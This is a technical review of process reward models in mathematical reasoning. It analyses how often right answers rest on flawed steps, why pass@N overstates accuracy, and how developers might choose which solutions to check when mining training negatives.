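
The lasting gap shows that best-of-N selection and tree search do not eliminate these solutions, but the methods may still reduce their share modestly. If automatic accuracy rose from 20% to 30% while the gap stayed at 5 points, the process error rate would fall from 25% to 17%.

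The evidence on PRMs also comes from only part of the study. Only the tree searches used a PRM, and people checked their output on the 100 MATH problems, for one Llama model and one Qwen model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results on AIME and Omni-MATH come from the outcome reward model.

### Which selected solutions are flawed

With best-of-256 on AIME, the general models had clearly higher process error rates than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped reasoning and made logical errors more often. In one example, this Llama model describes seven steps for solving an AIME problem, carries out none of them, and then gives the right answer, 245.

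The reward model may explain part of this difference. Qwen's developers trained it while building the Qwen2.5-Math models, so it may judge those models' solutions more reliably than Llama's.

For the largest Qwen model, the rate also rose with difficulty across all three problem sets, as it does without selection. Flawed right-answer solutions were longer than right-answer solutions in general, by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. But length again doesn't explain the trend, because Omni-MATH had a much higher rate than AIME even though its flawed solutions were shorter.

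Logical errors made up most of the flaws. Miscalculations also survived, sometimes because they didn't affect what the question asked for. One MATH problem asks only for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. A Qwen model calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still correctly answered 3.

Wang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME. One, Oat-Zero, had learned from rewards for right final answers only, and the other was the standard instruction-tuned version. With best-of-256, Oat-Zero got 30.0% of the problems right and had a process error rate of 25.9%, while the instruction-tuned model got 27.8% right and had a rate of 16.0%. The samples are small enough that a few solutions can change a comparison.

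On 90 problems, these percentages correspond to 7 flawed solutions out of 27 and 4 out of 25. Removing them leaves 20 sound solutions for Oat-Zero and 21 for the standard model, which puts the standard model ahead. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### Why pass@N is inflated more than best-of-N

Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples has the right answer. It is the upper limit for best-of-N, since a reward model can't select a right answer that no sample contains. For the largest Qwen model on AIME, automatic pass@N was far above automatic best-of-N. The gap shrank when Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, so even a reward model that recognised every flaw would gain less than automatic pass@N suggests.

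Some simple probability shows how this can happen. Suppose each sample has a probability v of being right with valid steps, and a probability f of being right with flawed steps. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of N has the right answer is

1 − (1 − v − f)^N,

and the chance that at least one is also sound is

1 − (1 − v)^N.

The table applies these formulas to an invented problem with v = 0.002 and f = 0.004.

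| Samples (N) | Chance of a right answer | Chance of a sound right answer | Share of successes with no sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 16 | 9.2% | 3.2% | 66% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 12.0% | 62% |
| 256 | 78.6% | 40.1% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 99.8% | 87.1% | 13% |

With 256 samples, the model produces a right answer 78.6% of the time, but reaches one by valid steps only 40.1% of the time. In about half of the apparent successes, there is no sound solution for a reward model to choose.

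Best-of-N gets less credit for such a problem because, on average, only 1.5 of the 256 samples have the right answer, and the reward model must score one of them above all the wrong ones. Best-of-N is more likely to succeed on problems where many samples have the right answer, and sound reasoning also tends to be more common on those problems. Pass@N gives full credit for a single right answer, so it gains more from the hard problems on which right answers are least trustworthy.

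In the invented example, the gap eventually closes because the model also produces a sound solution. If the model cannot solve the problem by valid steps, v is zero, and any right answers that more samples add come from flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues report a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. With 1,024 samples, pass@N was about 58%, but 26.7% when a solution also had to be sound. The stricter figure had levelled off by about 64 samples, while pass@N kept rising.

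With this many samples, guessing alone can produce a high pass@N. A program that picked 1,024 random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given AIME problem. Language models don't guess that blindly, but one right answer among 1,024 attempts is still weak evidence of sound reasoning.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) finds the same weakness on AIME 2025 using a different method. It measures how each part of a solution changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer, and flags solutions where that chance jumps late. From this test, it concludes that pass@N scores can be "very inflated".

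To estimate both versions of pass@N without repeating the whole experiment, Wen and colleagues draw one batch of G solutions to a problem. They count the C solutions with right answers and the D that are also sound. The estimate of ordinary pass@N is then

1 − (G − C choose N) / (G choose N),

where "G choose N" is the number of ways to pick N solutions from the batch. Putting D in place of C gives the stricter version. If a batch of 256 holds two right answers and only one of them is sound, the estimates for N = 128 are 75% and 50%.

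### When reranking helps

Selection can replace a flawed solution with a sound one only if the samples include a sound one and the reward model scores it higher. Sound solutions to grade-school problems are plentiful, so a test on those problems mostly measures whether the reward model scores sound solutions above flawed ones.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran such a test on GSM8K. Their models, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, generated 96 solutions to each problem. One selection method, majority voting, chose the most common answer and output a random solution with that answer. The other was voting weighted by a reward model. For each combination of model and selection method, people checked 200 solutions with right answers for "trace error", meaning at least one incorrect step.

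| How the model learned | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, then training on its own right-answer solutions | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | – |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions, then training on its own right-answer solutions | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | – |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions only | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

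The highest and lowest rates, 19.8% and 3.5%, come from models that differ in both training and selection method. Under majority voting, changing only the training lowers the rate from 19.8% to 11.4%. Using the PRM instead to select from the fine-tuned model's solutions lowers it further to 3.5%, so each change accounts for about half of the difference.

The ranges in brackets are wide because the raters often disagreed. The lower figure counts an error only when both raters found one, and the upper figure when either did. The ranges overlap, but reranking lowered the average in all three rows.

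It did so even though it raised the share of problems with right answers, from 77.7% to about 86% for the fine-tuned model with the PRM. The extra problems were probably harder, so the benefit on a fixed set of problems may be slightly larger than the table shows.

These raters looked only for major mistakes, meaning incorrect information or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. In one flawed example, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly finds six masks a day, but then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two to get the right answer, 12.

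The outcome reward model did almost as well as the PRM, although it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. Training with this reward model instead of the final-answer check also lowered trace error for the model in the first row from 12.4% to 5.5%.

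They warn that this may not carry over to other kinds of problems, because an incorrect step in grade-school mathematics rarely leads to the right answer. Incorrect steps often do lead to the right answer on olympiad problems, so an outcome reward model for those problems would be trained on many flawed solutions labelled as correct, and would be less likely to learn what a valid step looks like. This may be why reranking worked well on GSM8K but left a gap on AIME.

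In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues also tried reranking after every step. This raised the final-answer error rate by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with ranking complete solutions.

Flawed reasoning behind a right answer may be harder to detect than a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues plotted language models' internal representations of solutions in two dimensions. Sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers formed fairly distinct clusters, but solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning were scattered across both, slightly more often near the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that these flawed solutions may be inherently difficult to detect. The plots are weak evidence for this, because reducing the data to two dimensions can hide differences that a trained reward model could still use.

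### Sampling until a solution passes

Best-of-N compares solutions with one another, while some systems instead keep sampling until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this second approach for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They checked programs against the tests supplied with each task in two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and then used a much larger set of hidden tests to see whether the passing programs were correct.

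A program that passes only the weak tests is similar to a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but the original tests didn't catch the error because their lists contained no decimals.

Extra attempts at a task raise the chance of getting a passing program, but not the chance that the program is correct. In the invented mathematics problem above, the first right answer has a one-in-three chance of being sound, whether it appears on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. So if a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

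Across a whole benchmark, the share of passing programs that were incorrect rose with the number of attempts. The models produced passing programs for most easy tasks early, which left the harder tasks, where false passes were more common. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

They also asked when to stop making attempts. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, an incorrect one that passes is worth −4, and returning nothing is worth 0. A passing program is worth returning only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. With these values, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

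Pass@N is closer to this procedure than best-of-N is, because it also checks every sample against the reference answer and gives credit if any sample matches. A reward model that ranks all N solutions could do better by choosing a sound solution over a flawed one.

Weaker models were more likely to produce false passes in this study. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, which seems to contradict this result. Both can hold if one result measures the share of passing outputs that are wrong and the other measures the share of wrong outputs that pass. Suppose a weak model is wrong half the time and 10% of its errors pass, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 20% of its errors pass. If all correct outputs pass, about 9% of the weak model's passing outputs are wrong, compared with 2% of the strong model's.

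### Stronger PRMs and longer reasoning

PRMs have improved since these experiments, but tests of selection still tend to measure only final answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, compares PRMs by the average accuracy of their picks from 8 to 128 samples, using six models to generate the solutions. Its new PRM scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a strong earlier one. The comparison counts a flawed solution with the right answer as a success, so the gain could come from picking more sound solutions, more flawed ones with right answers, or both.

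The same paper uses the last step's score as the score of the whole solution, so a low score for an earlier step doesn't automatically lower the solution's score, whereas it would with a product or minimum. A flawed solution can therefore be selected even when the PRM gave the flawed step a low score, unless the last step's score also reflects the earlier steps.

Better average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a PRM rejects subtle flaws. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* finds that current PRMs of several designs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

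Searching more widely with such a PRM can make the problem worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Search guided by a PRM or an outcome-based value model beat repeated sampling with few samples, but fell behind as the number grew. The paper attributes this to reward models that misrank solutions and discard valid lines of reasoning. If the search discards every valid line, any right answer that remains must come from flawed reasoning, though this result doesn't show how often that happens.

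None of these studies compares the share of flawed solutions among a strong recent PRM's picks with the share among random right-answer solutions from the same samples. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit on GSM8K extends to harder problems.

There is also little evidence on models that reason at length before answering. Wang and colleagues ran one small test on AIME, using weighted voting over 64 samples from a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. Of 69 right answers, only two (about 3%) had errors in the final write-up, and the longer reasoning behind those two was correct. But many write-ups left out so much detail that the annotators had difficulty checking them. The study did not cover methods in which a model repeatedly revises one solution instead of sampling many in parallel.

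Automatic checks may overstate how well newer models reason. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines Wen and colleagues' stricter version of pass@N, in which a judge model must also approve the reasoning. Between two generations of models, the average gap between the ordinary and stricter scores fell from 19.7 to 4.1 points. But when the researchers inserted errors into solutions, the judge models did not reliably detect them and mostly responded to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. The gap could therefore have shrunk because the newer models got more answers right, even if their reasoning was no better.

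## How many of a reward model's mistakes does a wrong-answer filter miss?

The filter misses every high-scoring solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step. Their share of the PRM's mistakes depends on how often the PRM accepts solutions with right answers but invalid steps, how often it accepts solutions with wrong answers, and how many of each kind the language model writes.

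### How often PRMs locate the flaw

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The Qwen team had trained four of these PRMs itself, using step labels from different sources.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Flaws located behind right answers | Sound OlympiadBench solutions passed |
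|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 3.8% | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 22.2% | 41.3% |
| Judge model (the same 860,000 samples) | 860,000 | 26.2% | 97.1% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 38.2% | 87.3% |

The third column is only an indirect measure of how often each PRM accepted a flawed solution as correct. ProcessBench gives a PRM credit only if the earliest step it marks as incorrect is the first error. A PRM that flags a different step gets no credit, even though it didn't accept the solution.

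The results for an older PRM, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, indicate that the Qwen team kept this rule for the extracted solutions. That PRM flagged at least one step in 57% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, but its accuracy on the flawed solutions with right answers was only 7.5%. If any flag had counted as a correct detection, that accuracy would almost certainly have been much higher.

The second PRM in the table has the same problem. It flagged 59% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, so it probably flagged many flawed ones too, but at the wrong step. The Math-Shepherd PRM flagged only 6% of the sound ones, so it probably accepted most of the flawed solutions outright. The PRM trained on PRM800K falls in between. On Omni-MATH, it located 28% of the flaws behind right answers and flagged about 14% of sound solutions. If it also flagged the wrong step in about 14% of the flawed solutions,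 it accepted the remaining 60% or so.

Being accepted is also easier than ranking high. Zheng and colleagues used a threshold to turn numerical scores into verdicts, so a solution can be accepted without scoring high enough for best-of-N to select it or for a mining loop to keep it.

The averages in the table give each of the four problem sets equal weight, so the seven GSM8K solutions count for a quarter of the result. If every solution counts equally instead, the PRM trained on PRM800K has a score of 33%, having located 174 of the 521 flaws. The score for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM, drops from 27.8% to 17%.

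The Qwen team's two released PRMs did better. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 56% of the 521 flaws, and the 72-billion-parameter version located 66%, so even the best PRM in the comparison failed to locate about a third of them.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports a similar weakness on PRMBench, a benchmark that tests PRMs on individual steps. A Qwen PRM with 7 billion parameters correctly identified 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B caught 74% of the incorrect steps but also rejected almost half of the correct ones. These figures aren't limited to solutions with right answers.

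### Do some PRMs check the answer instead of the steps?

One possible reason PRMs miss these flaws is that they respond mainly to the final answer. To check for this, the Qwen team recorded which step scored lowest in the solutions that PRMs selected in best-of-8. The lowest score limits the total, so if it usually falls on the last step, which typically states the answer, that step influences the choice most.

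For four open PRMs, the share of cases in which the lowest score fell on the last step was as follows: 54.6% and 52.9% for the two versions of EurusPRM, 44.5% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and 42.2% for Skywork-PRM-7B. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, the share would range from 20% for five-step solutions to 11% for nine-step solutions.

The best way to combine step scores also differed between PRMs. With the PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels, ranking solutions by the last step's score gave an average accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 64.1% for ranking by the lowest step score. With the PRM trained on PRM800K, the lowest score did slightly better than the last, at 65.6% compared with 64.7%. This fits the idea that a Monte Carlo score is a forecast of the final answer, since the last forecast can be based on the whole solution.

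But answer checking can't explain every failure. The PRM that located only 3.8% of the flaws gave its lowest score to the last step in 9.8% of cases. Which step scores lowest also means little when all the scores are close to 1, as is probably common among solutions that a PRM has selected.

If a PRM relies on the final answer, it will accept flawed solutions with right answers more readily than those with wrong answers. The filter would then miss a larger share of the PRM's mistakes.

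### Are flaws behind right answers harder to detect?

The Qwen team doesn't compare PRMs' accuracy on solutions with right and wrong answers, but it can be calculated from the published results. On MATH, the PRM trained on PRM800K located about 285 of 594 first errors. It located 47 of the 94 in solutions with right answers (50.0%), which leaves about 238 of the 500 in solutions with wrong answers (47.6%). The table gives the same calculation for four PRMs that the Qwen team trained.

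| PRM | MATH: right / wrong answers | OlympiadBench: right / wrong answers | Omni-MATH: right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd | 9.6% / 20.6% | 4.3% / 8.4% | 1.2% / 5.4% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 50.0% / 47.6% | 31.7% / 37.0% | 28.2% / 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1% / 68.0% | 48.4% / 58.0% | 56.0% / 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6% / 73.8% | 62.7% / 69.6% | 64.5% / 65.0% |

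The Math-Shepherd PRM located errors about twice as often in wrong-answer solutions as in right-answer ones on MATH and OlympiadBench, and more than four times as often on Omni-MATH. This would be expected from its training on Monte Carlo labels, which tend to mark an invalid step as correct if the final answer is right. The other three PRMs did about equally well on both groups for MATH and Omni-MATH. On OlympiadBench, they were 5 to 10 percentage points worse when the answer was right, though with 161 such solutions some of that gap could be chance.

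### Calculating the missed share

Suppose a language model gets the right answer with probability p, and a share f of its right-answer solutions are flawed. A PRM accepts a flawed right-answer solution with probability s_r and a wrong-answer solution with probability s_w. Out of all solutions, the PRM wrongly accepts p × f × s_r with right answers and (1 − p) × s_w with wrong answers. The filter can collect only the second group, so the share of mistakes it misses is

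p × f × s_r / (p × f × s_r + (1 − p) × s_w).

If the PRM is equally likely to accept both kinds, s_r and s_w cancel out, and the missed share is the proportion of flawed solutions that have right answers. The second column below assumes that f stays at 43.4%, the rate the Qwen team measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Omni-MATH.

| Answer accuracy (p) | Missed share if f stays at 43.4% | Value of f that would keep the missed share at 16% |
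|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 70% | 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 80% | 2% |

As accuracy rises, the filter has fewer wrong answers to collect. Keeping f fixed is only an illustration, because a model that solves 90% of the problems probably reasons better than one that solves 30%. The last column shows how far f would have to fall to cancel the effect of higher accuracy.

Whether f falls that far depends on b, the probability that a flawed solution reaches the right answer. If sound solutions always reach the right answer, and the PRM accepts flawed solutions equally often whether their answers are right or wrong, the share of mistakes the filter misses equals b. When the model writing the solutions improves by replacing flawed solutions with sound ones, the mistakes the filter catches and those it misses shrink in proportion, so the missed share stays the same. It rises only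 if the remaining flawed solutions are more likely to reach the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that f can become very small. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions, and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. It attributes this to MATH having so many possible answers that it is hard to reach the right one by accident. Human checks on MATH found much higher rates, 11.9% and 18.8%, but those were for models released in 2024, and a judge model may also miss some flaws.

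The same paper also tested a task with few possible answers, in which a model judges which of two responses is better and explains why. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed explanation 26.1% of the time, and a smaller model did so 44.2% of the time. With only two options, b would be about 50% even for a model that guessed blindly.

A low f doesn't guarantee a low missed share either. If a model gets 98% of the problems right and only 2% of those solutions are flawed, right-answer and wrong-answer flaws are about equally common. The filter would still miss about half of the PRM's mistakes, though there would be few mistakes in total.

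#### Estimates from real solutions

A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gives a similar result. Its process error rates (f) were 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH and 27.4% on OlympiadBench, while majority voting over eight samples got 96.7%, 87.1% and 44.4% of the problems right. If we use those accuracies as estimates of p and assume the PRM accepts both kinds of flaw equally often, the filter would miss 60% of the mistakes on GSM8K, 45% on MATH and 18% on OlympiadBench. The missed share is highest on GSM8K, the easiest set, even though f is lowest there.

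Majority voting usually beats a single sample, so these figures are probably too high. If the accuracies were 5 points lower, the figures would be 36%, 35% and 15%. The figures also come from one model on different problem sets, and the trend could differ for a series of better models on the same problems.

ProcessBench itself gives a lower range. The shares of its flawed solutions that have right answers are:

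| Problem set | Flawed solutions with right answers | All flawed solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 207 | 3.4% |
| MATH | 94 | 594 | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 661 | 24.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 759 | 34.1% |

These shares don't carry over to a real mining loop, because ProcessBench has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which fixes p at 50%. If the process error rate on Omni-MATH stayed the same, the share would be 11% for a model that gets 20% of the problems right and 67% for one that gets 80% right. On GSM8K, also with the same process error rate, the share would rise from 3.4% to 40% for a model that gets 95% right.

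Using the measured miss rates instead of assuming equal acceptance changes the estimate little. Of the 293 OlympiadBench errors that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed to locate, 83 (28%) were in solutions with right answers, compared with 24.4% under equal acceptance.

Two sets of results from newer models imply higher shares. In *Right Is Not Enough*, about two thirds of the flawed solutions reached the right answer. On the inequality problems of Sheng and colleagues, 40% did, averaged over all models and using a strict definition of a flaw. The filter could therefore miss anywhere from a small minority to most of a PRM's mistakes on difficult problems with a definite answer, depending mainly on how often the language model gets the answer right.

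### Does training on wrong answers also fix the missed mistakes?

The missed share counts solutions that never enter the training data, but a PRM may not need them. It learns to judge steps, so a negative example that cancels the 3s in 13/39 to get 1/9 may also teach it to reject cancelling the 6s in 16/64, which gives the correct answer of 1/4. If so, the filter could miss 80% of the mistakes and do little harm.

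A simple example shows how much depends on this transfer. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are sound, 30% reach right answers through flawed reasoning, and 30% have wrong answers. The PRM accepts every sound solution and half of each of the other two groups, and rejects the rest. Half of the flawed solutions it accepts have right answers, so the filter misses half of the PRM's mistakes.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proves that, as N grows, the chance that best-of-N with such a PRM picks a correct solution approaches the share of correct solutions among those the PRM accepts. If "correct" means sound, that share is 40 / (40 + 30), or 57%. If mining teaches the PRM to reject all wrong-answer solutions but no flawed solutions with right answers, the limit rises to 40 / (40 + 15), or 73%. The other 27% of picks would be flawed solutions with right answers, which a test that checks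 only final answers would count as successes. If the training transferred completely to these solutions, every pick would be sound.

#### Evidence for transfer

PRM800K provides the strongest evidence for transfer. Most of its solutions have wrong answers, yet the PRM trained on it was the best of the four at locating flaws behind right answers, and it used the fewest training samples. Although PRM800K's human labels covered only MATH problems, this PRM also did better on the two olympiad-level sets than the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo or judge labels.

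An accuracy of 38.2% is still low, but the filter can't be the main reason, because this PRM missed flaws behind wrong answers about as often. If it had learned only from the final answers in training, it should have been clearly less accurate on the right-answer group.

Lightman and colleagues report an indirect sign of transfer. They trained small outcome reward models on the same solutions, labelled either by checking the final answer or by their large PRM, which was trained on PRM800K. The models trained on the large PRM's labels were noticeably better at picking solutions with right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better handling of right answers reached through incorrect reasoning, but they didn't measure how many such solutions it caught.

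Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained without human labels, provides further support. Its training pipeline kept only solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model agreed, so an invalid step would seldom have been labeled negative if a model often reached the right answer from it. Even so, on Omni-MATH it located 56.0% of the flaws in solutions with right answers and 54.8% of those in solutions with wrong answers.

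#### Reasons for doubt

PRM800K's advantage may come from its human labels rather than its wrong answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* used the same problems and solutions for its Monte Carlo and judge labels, so the difference between 22.2% and 26.2% comes only from the labels. PRM800K differs in its labellers, its problems and the model that wrote its solutions. The four PRMs don't show what would happen if the same people labelled one set of solutions with the wrong-answer filter and another without it.

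The judge-labelled data had no wrong-answer filter, so it could include solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning as negative examples whenever the judge model detected the error. A PRM trained on this data still did worse than one trained on PRM800K. This suggests that accurate labels matter more than including such solutions, but a PRM may still benefit from including them.

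ProcessBench may also overstate how well transfer would work in a mining loop. Its solutions are ordinary samples, not mined exploits. After several rounds of mining, the remaining right-answer exploits would be the ones that training on wrong answers had failed to fix. The solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded probably also included some of the subtlest flaws.

Training PRMs on wrong answers should transfer least to flaws that rarely produce one, such as assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral. ProcessBench doesn't label types of error, so we can't tell from its results whether PRMs trained this way overlook such assumptions more often than miscalculations.

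## How can right-answer solutions be chosen for checking?

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 flawed right-answer solutions as negatives and checks right-answer solutions at random. This takes about 196,000 checks at the 5.1% process error rate that the Qwen team measured for its own model on GSM8K, and about 23,000 at the 43.4% rate on Omni-MATH. Both figures assume a checker that finds every flaw and raises no false alarms.

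Duan and colleagues' judge model, QwQ-32B, wrote about 1,920 tokens for each solution it checked. At that length, checking 196,000 solutions would take about 376 million tokens, and checking 23,000 would take about 44 million. Even the larger job is feasible for a model, since Duan and colleagues labelled 624,000 solutions with the same judge. It probably isn't feasible for people, who would need about 33,000 hours at ten minutes per solution.

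Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, checked right-answer solutions without trying to reduce the amount of checking. They had Llama and Qwen models write solutions to about 17,000 mathematics problems, then reversed the wrong-answer filter by keeping only solutions with right answers. A judge model located the first error, if any, in each. They used the resulting 85,000 examples to train a small judge model.

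A mining loop looks for flawed solutions that the current PRM accepts. Suppose the PRM accepts half of the flawed right-answer solutions and 90% of the sound ones. If developers check only accepted solutions, the share with a flaw falls from 5.1% to 2.9% on GSM8K and from 43.4% to 30% on Omni-MATH. Finding 10,000 exploits would then take about 345,000 checks on GSM8K and 33,000 on Omni-MATH. A high score for a wrong-answer solution shows that the PRM made a mistake, but when the answer is right, a high score from a reasonably good PRM makes a flaw less likely. Developers therefore need another way to choose which right-answer solutions to check.

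### Problems that the generator rarely solves

Problem difficulty is the best-supported signal for choosing which right-answer solutions to check. Ding and colleagues had a model write several solutions to each problem and grouped the problems by how often it got the right answer. They used Qwen3-32B as a judge to identify flawed reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, flawed reasoning was most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved.

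Ding and colleagues used these groups to imitate the stages of a model's training, not to choose solutions for a PRM, so there is evidence for the pattern but not yet for the selection rule. When they trained a model by rewarding right final answers, its accuracy rose, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Success rate may therefore be a good way to compare problems for one model, but a rise in that rate over time doesn't show that the flaws are disappearing.

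Rarely solved problems also yield few right answers to check. If a solution takes 625 tokens to write, the average in Duan and colleagues' data, and a check takes 1,920, the cost of one negative is

(625 / p + 1,920) / f,

where p is the share of solutions with right answers and f is the process error rate. The table uses invented values of f.

| Share of right answers (p) | Process error rate (f) | Tokens per negative, including writing | Tokens per negative, checking only |
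|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 24,000 | 3,200 |
| 50% | 30% | 10,600 | 6,400 |
| 90% | 5% | 52,300 | 38,400 |

If the developer has to generate new solutions, problems of medium difficulty take the least work in this example. If the loop has already sampled many solutions to find wrong answers, only the checking remains, so the developer should start with the problems the model rarely solves.

Spreading the checks over many problems may also help. Duan and colleagues trained a PRM on 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, and it had an average F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on PRM800K, which has more solutions but covers at most 12,000 problems, scored 0.575. Duan and colleagues attribute the higher score to the variety of problems, but the two datasets also differ in their labellers and in the models that wrote the solutions.

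### Answers that are easy to guess

Developers could first check right-answer solutions to problems whose answers are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and problems with small whole-number answers. This is only a proposal. Ding and colleagues name answer-guessing as a typical flaw, but they don't test whether solutions to these problems are flawed more often.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers came from flawed reasoning far more often when it chose between two responses than when it solved MATH problems. But listing the options made little difference on Sheng and colleagues' inequality problems.

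A more direct test would be to have the model answer without any working, as Mang and colleagues did to look for memorised answers. A correct guess isn't suspicious in itself, since the model may also be able to solve the problem properly, so it would be more useful to compare success rates with and without working. If the model gets a problem right 20% of the time either way, the working may contribute nothing, and its correct solutions to that problem would be good candidates for a check.

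### Disagreement between a PRM and a judge model

If the PRM accepts a solution but a judge model finds an error in it, one of them is wrong. That disagreement would be a strong reason to check the solution, but looking for it saves no money when the judge is itself the costly checker. It can save money if a cheap judge screens solutions for an expensive judge or a person.

Suppose a fast judge flags 80% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. At a process error rate of 5.1%, about 30% of the solutions it flags are flawed. Finding 10,000 flawed solutions then takes about 33,000 thorough checks, compared with 196,000 without the judge, although the judge has to read about 245,000 solutions. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge because a 32-billion-parameter one was too slow for their purposes, but they used it to adjust rewards for a problem-solving model, not to select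 solutions for a PRM.

Some pipelines already produce such disagreements and discard them. Duan and colleagues report that the Qwen team discarded 40% of its 860,000 solutions, about 344,000, because the Monte Carlo labels and the judge model disagreed. The solutions that were labeled correct by Monte Carlo but rejected by the judge should include many that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, along with some sound ones that the judge wrongly rejected. Rechecking this group would take little work because the first round of labels already exists.

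Juneja and colleagues tested a related signal, disagreement between two PRMs, as an alternative to their own method. They trained both PRMs on PRM800K from different random starting points, trained a generator against them, and selected samples with unusually variable scores. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the final PRM gave an average accuracy of 76.1% over five benchmarks, against 83.3% for their own method. With Gemma-3-27B, it gave 59.9% against 81.8%. They had adapted a technique that others designed for outcome reward models, so the result may not show the technique at its best. But two PRMs trained on the same labels probably miss many of the same errors, and an error that both accept produces no disagreement.

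### Uncertainty of the PRM

Duan and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of a selection signal with ActPRM, their uncertainty-based method.

The PRM has one shared language model with many small output layers, called heads, on top. Each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. Tests with different numbers of heads showed little improvement beyond about 32. For each step, the method calculates the mean of these estimates and their standard deviation, which measures how far the heads disagree. It selects a solution if, at any step up to and including the first one the PRM considers incorrect, either of these conditions holds:

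- the mean lies between 0.05 and 0.95;
- the standard deviation is above 0.005.

For example, a solution goes to the judge if it has a step with a mean of 0.90. A step with a mean of 0.98 qualifies the solution only if the heads disagree enough. The PRM trains only on solutions the judge has labelled.

In a first experiment with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM scored 0.673 on ProcessBench using half the labels, the same score as training on all of them. This was 3.3 points better than random selection with the same number of labels. With 62.5% of the labels, ActPRM scored 0.680. Using only one of the two conditions gave worse results than using both.

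Duan and colleagues then applied the trained PRM to 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 for labelling, which left the judge with 47% fewer solutions to label. The paper's abstract gives the share retained as 60%, which doesn't match these counts. After further training, ActPRM scored 0.750 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.735 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Continuing to train the Qwen PRM on the same data raised its score to 0.760. The judge scored 0.816.

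To test whether selection was responsible, they compared training on 256,000 solutions from the selected set with training on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better results.

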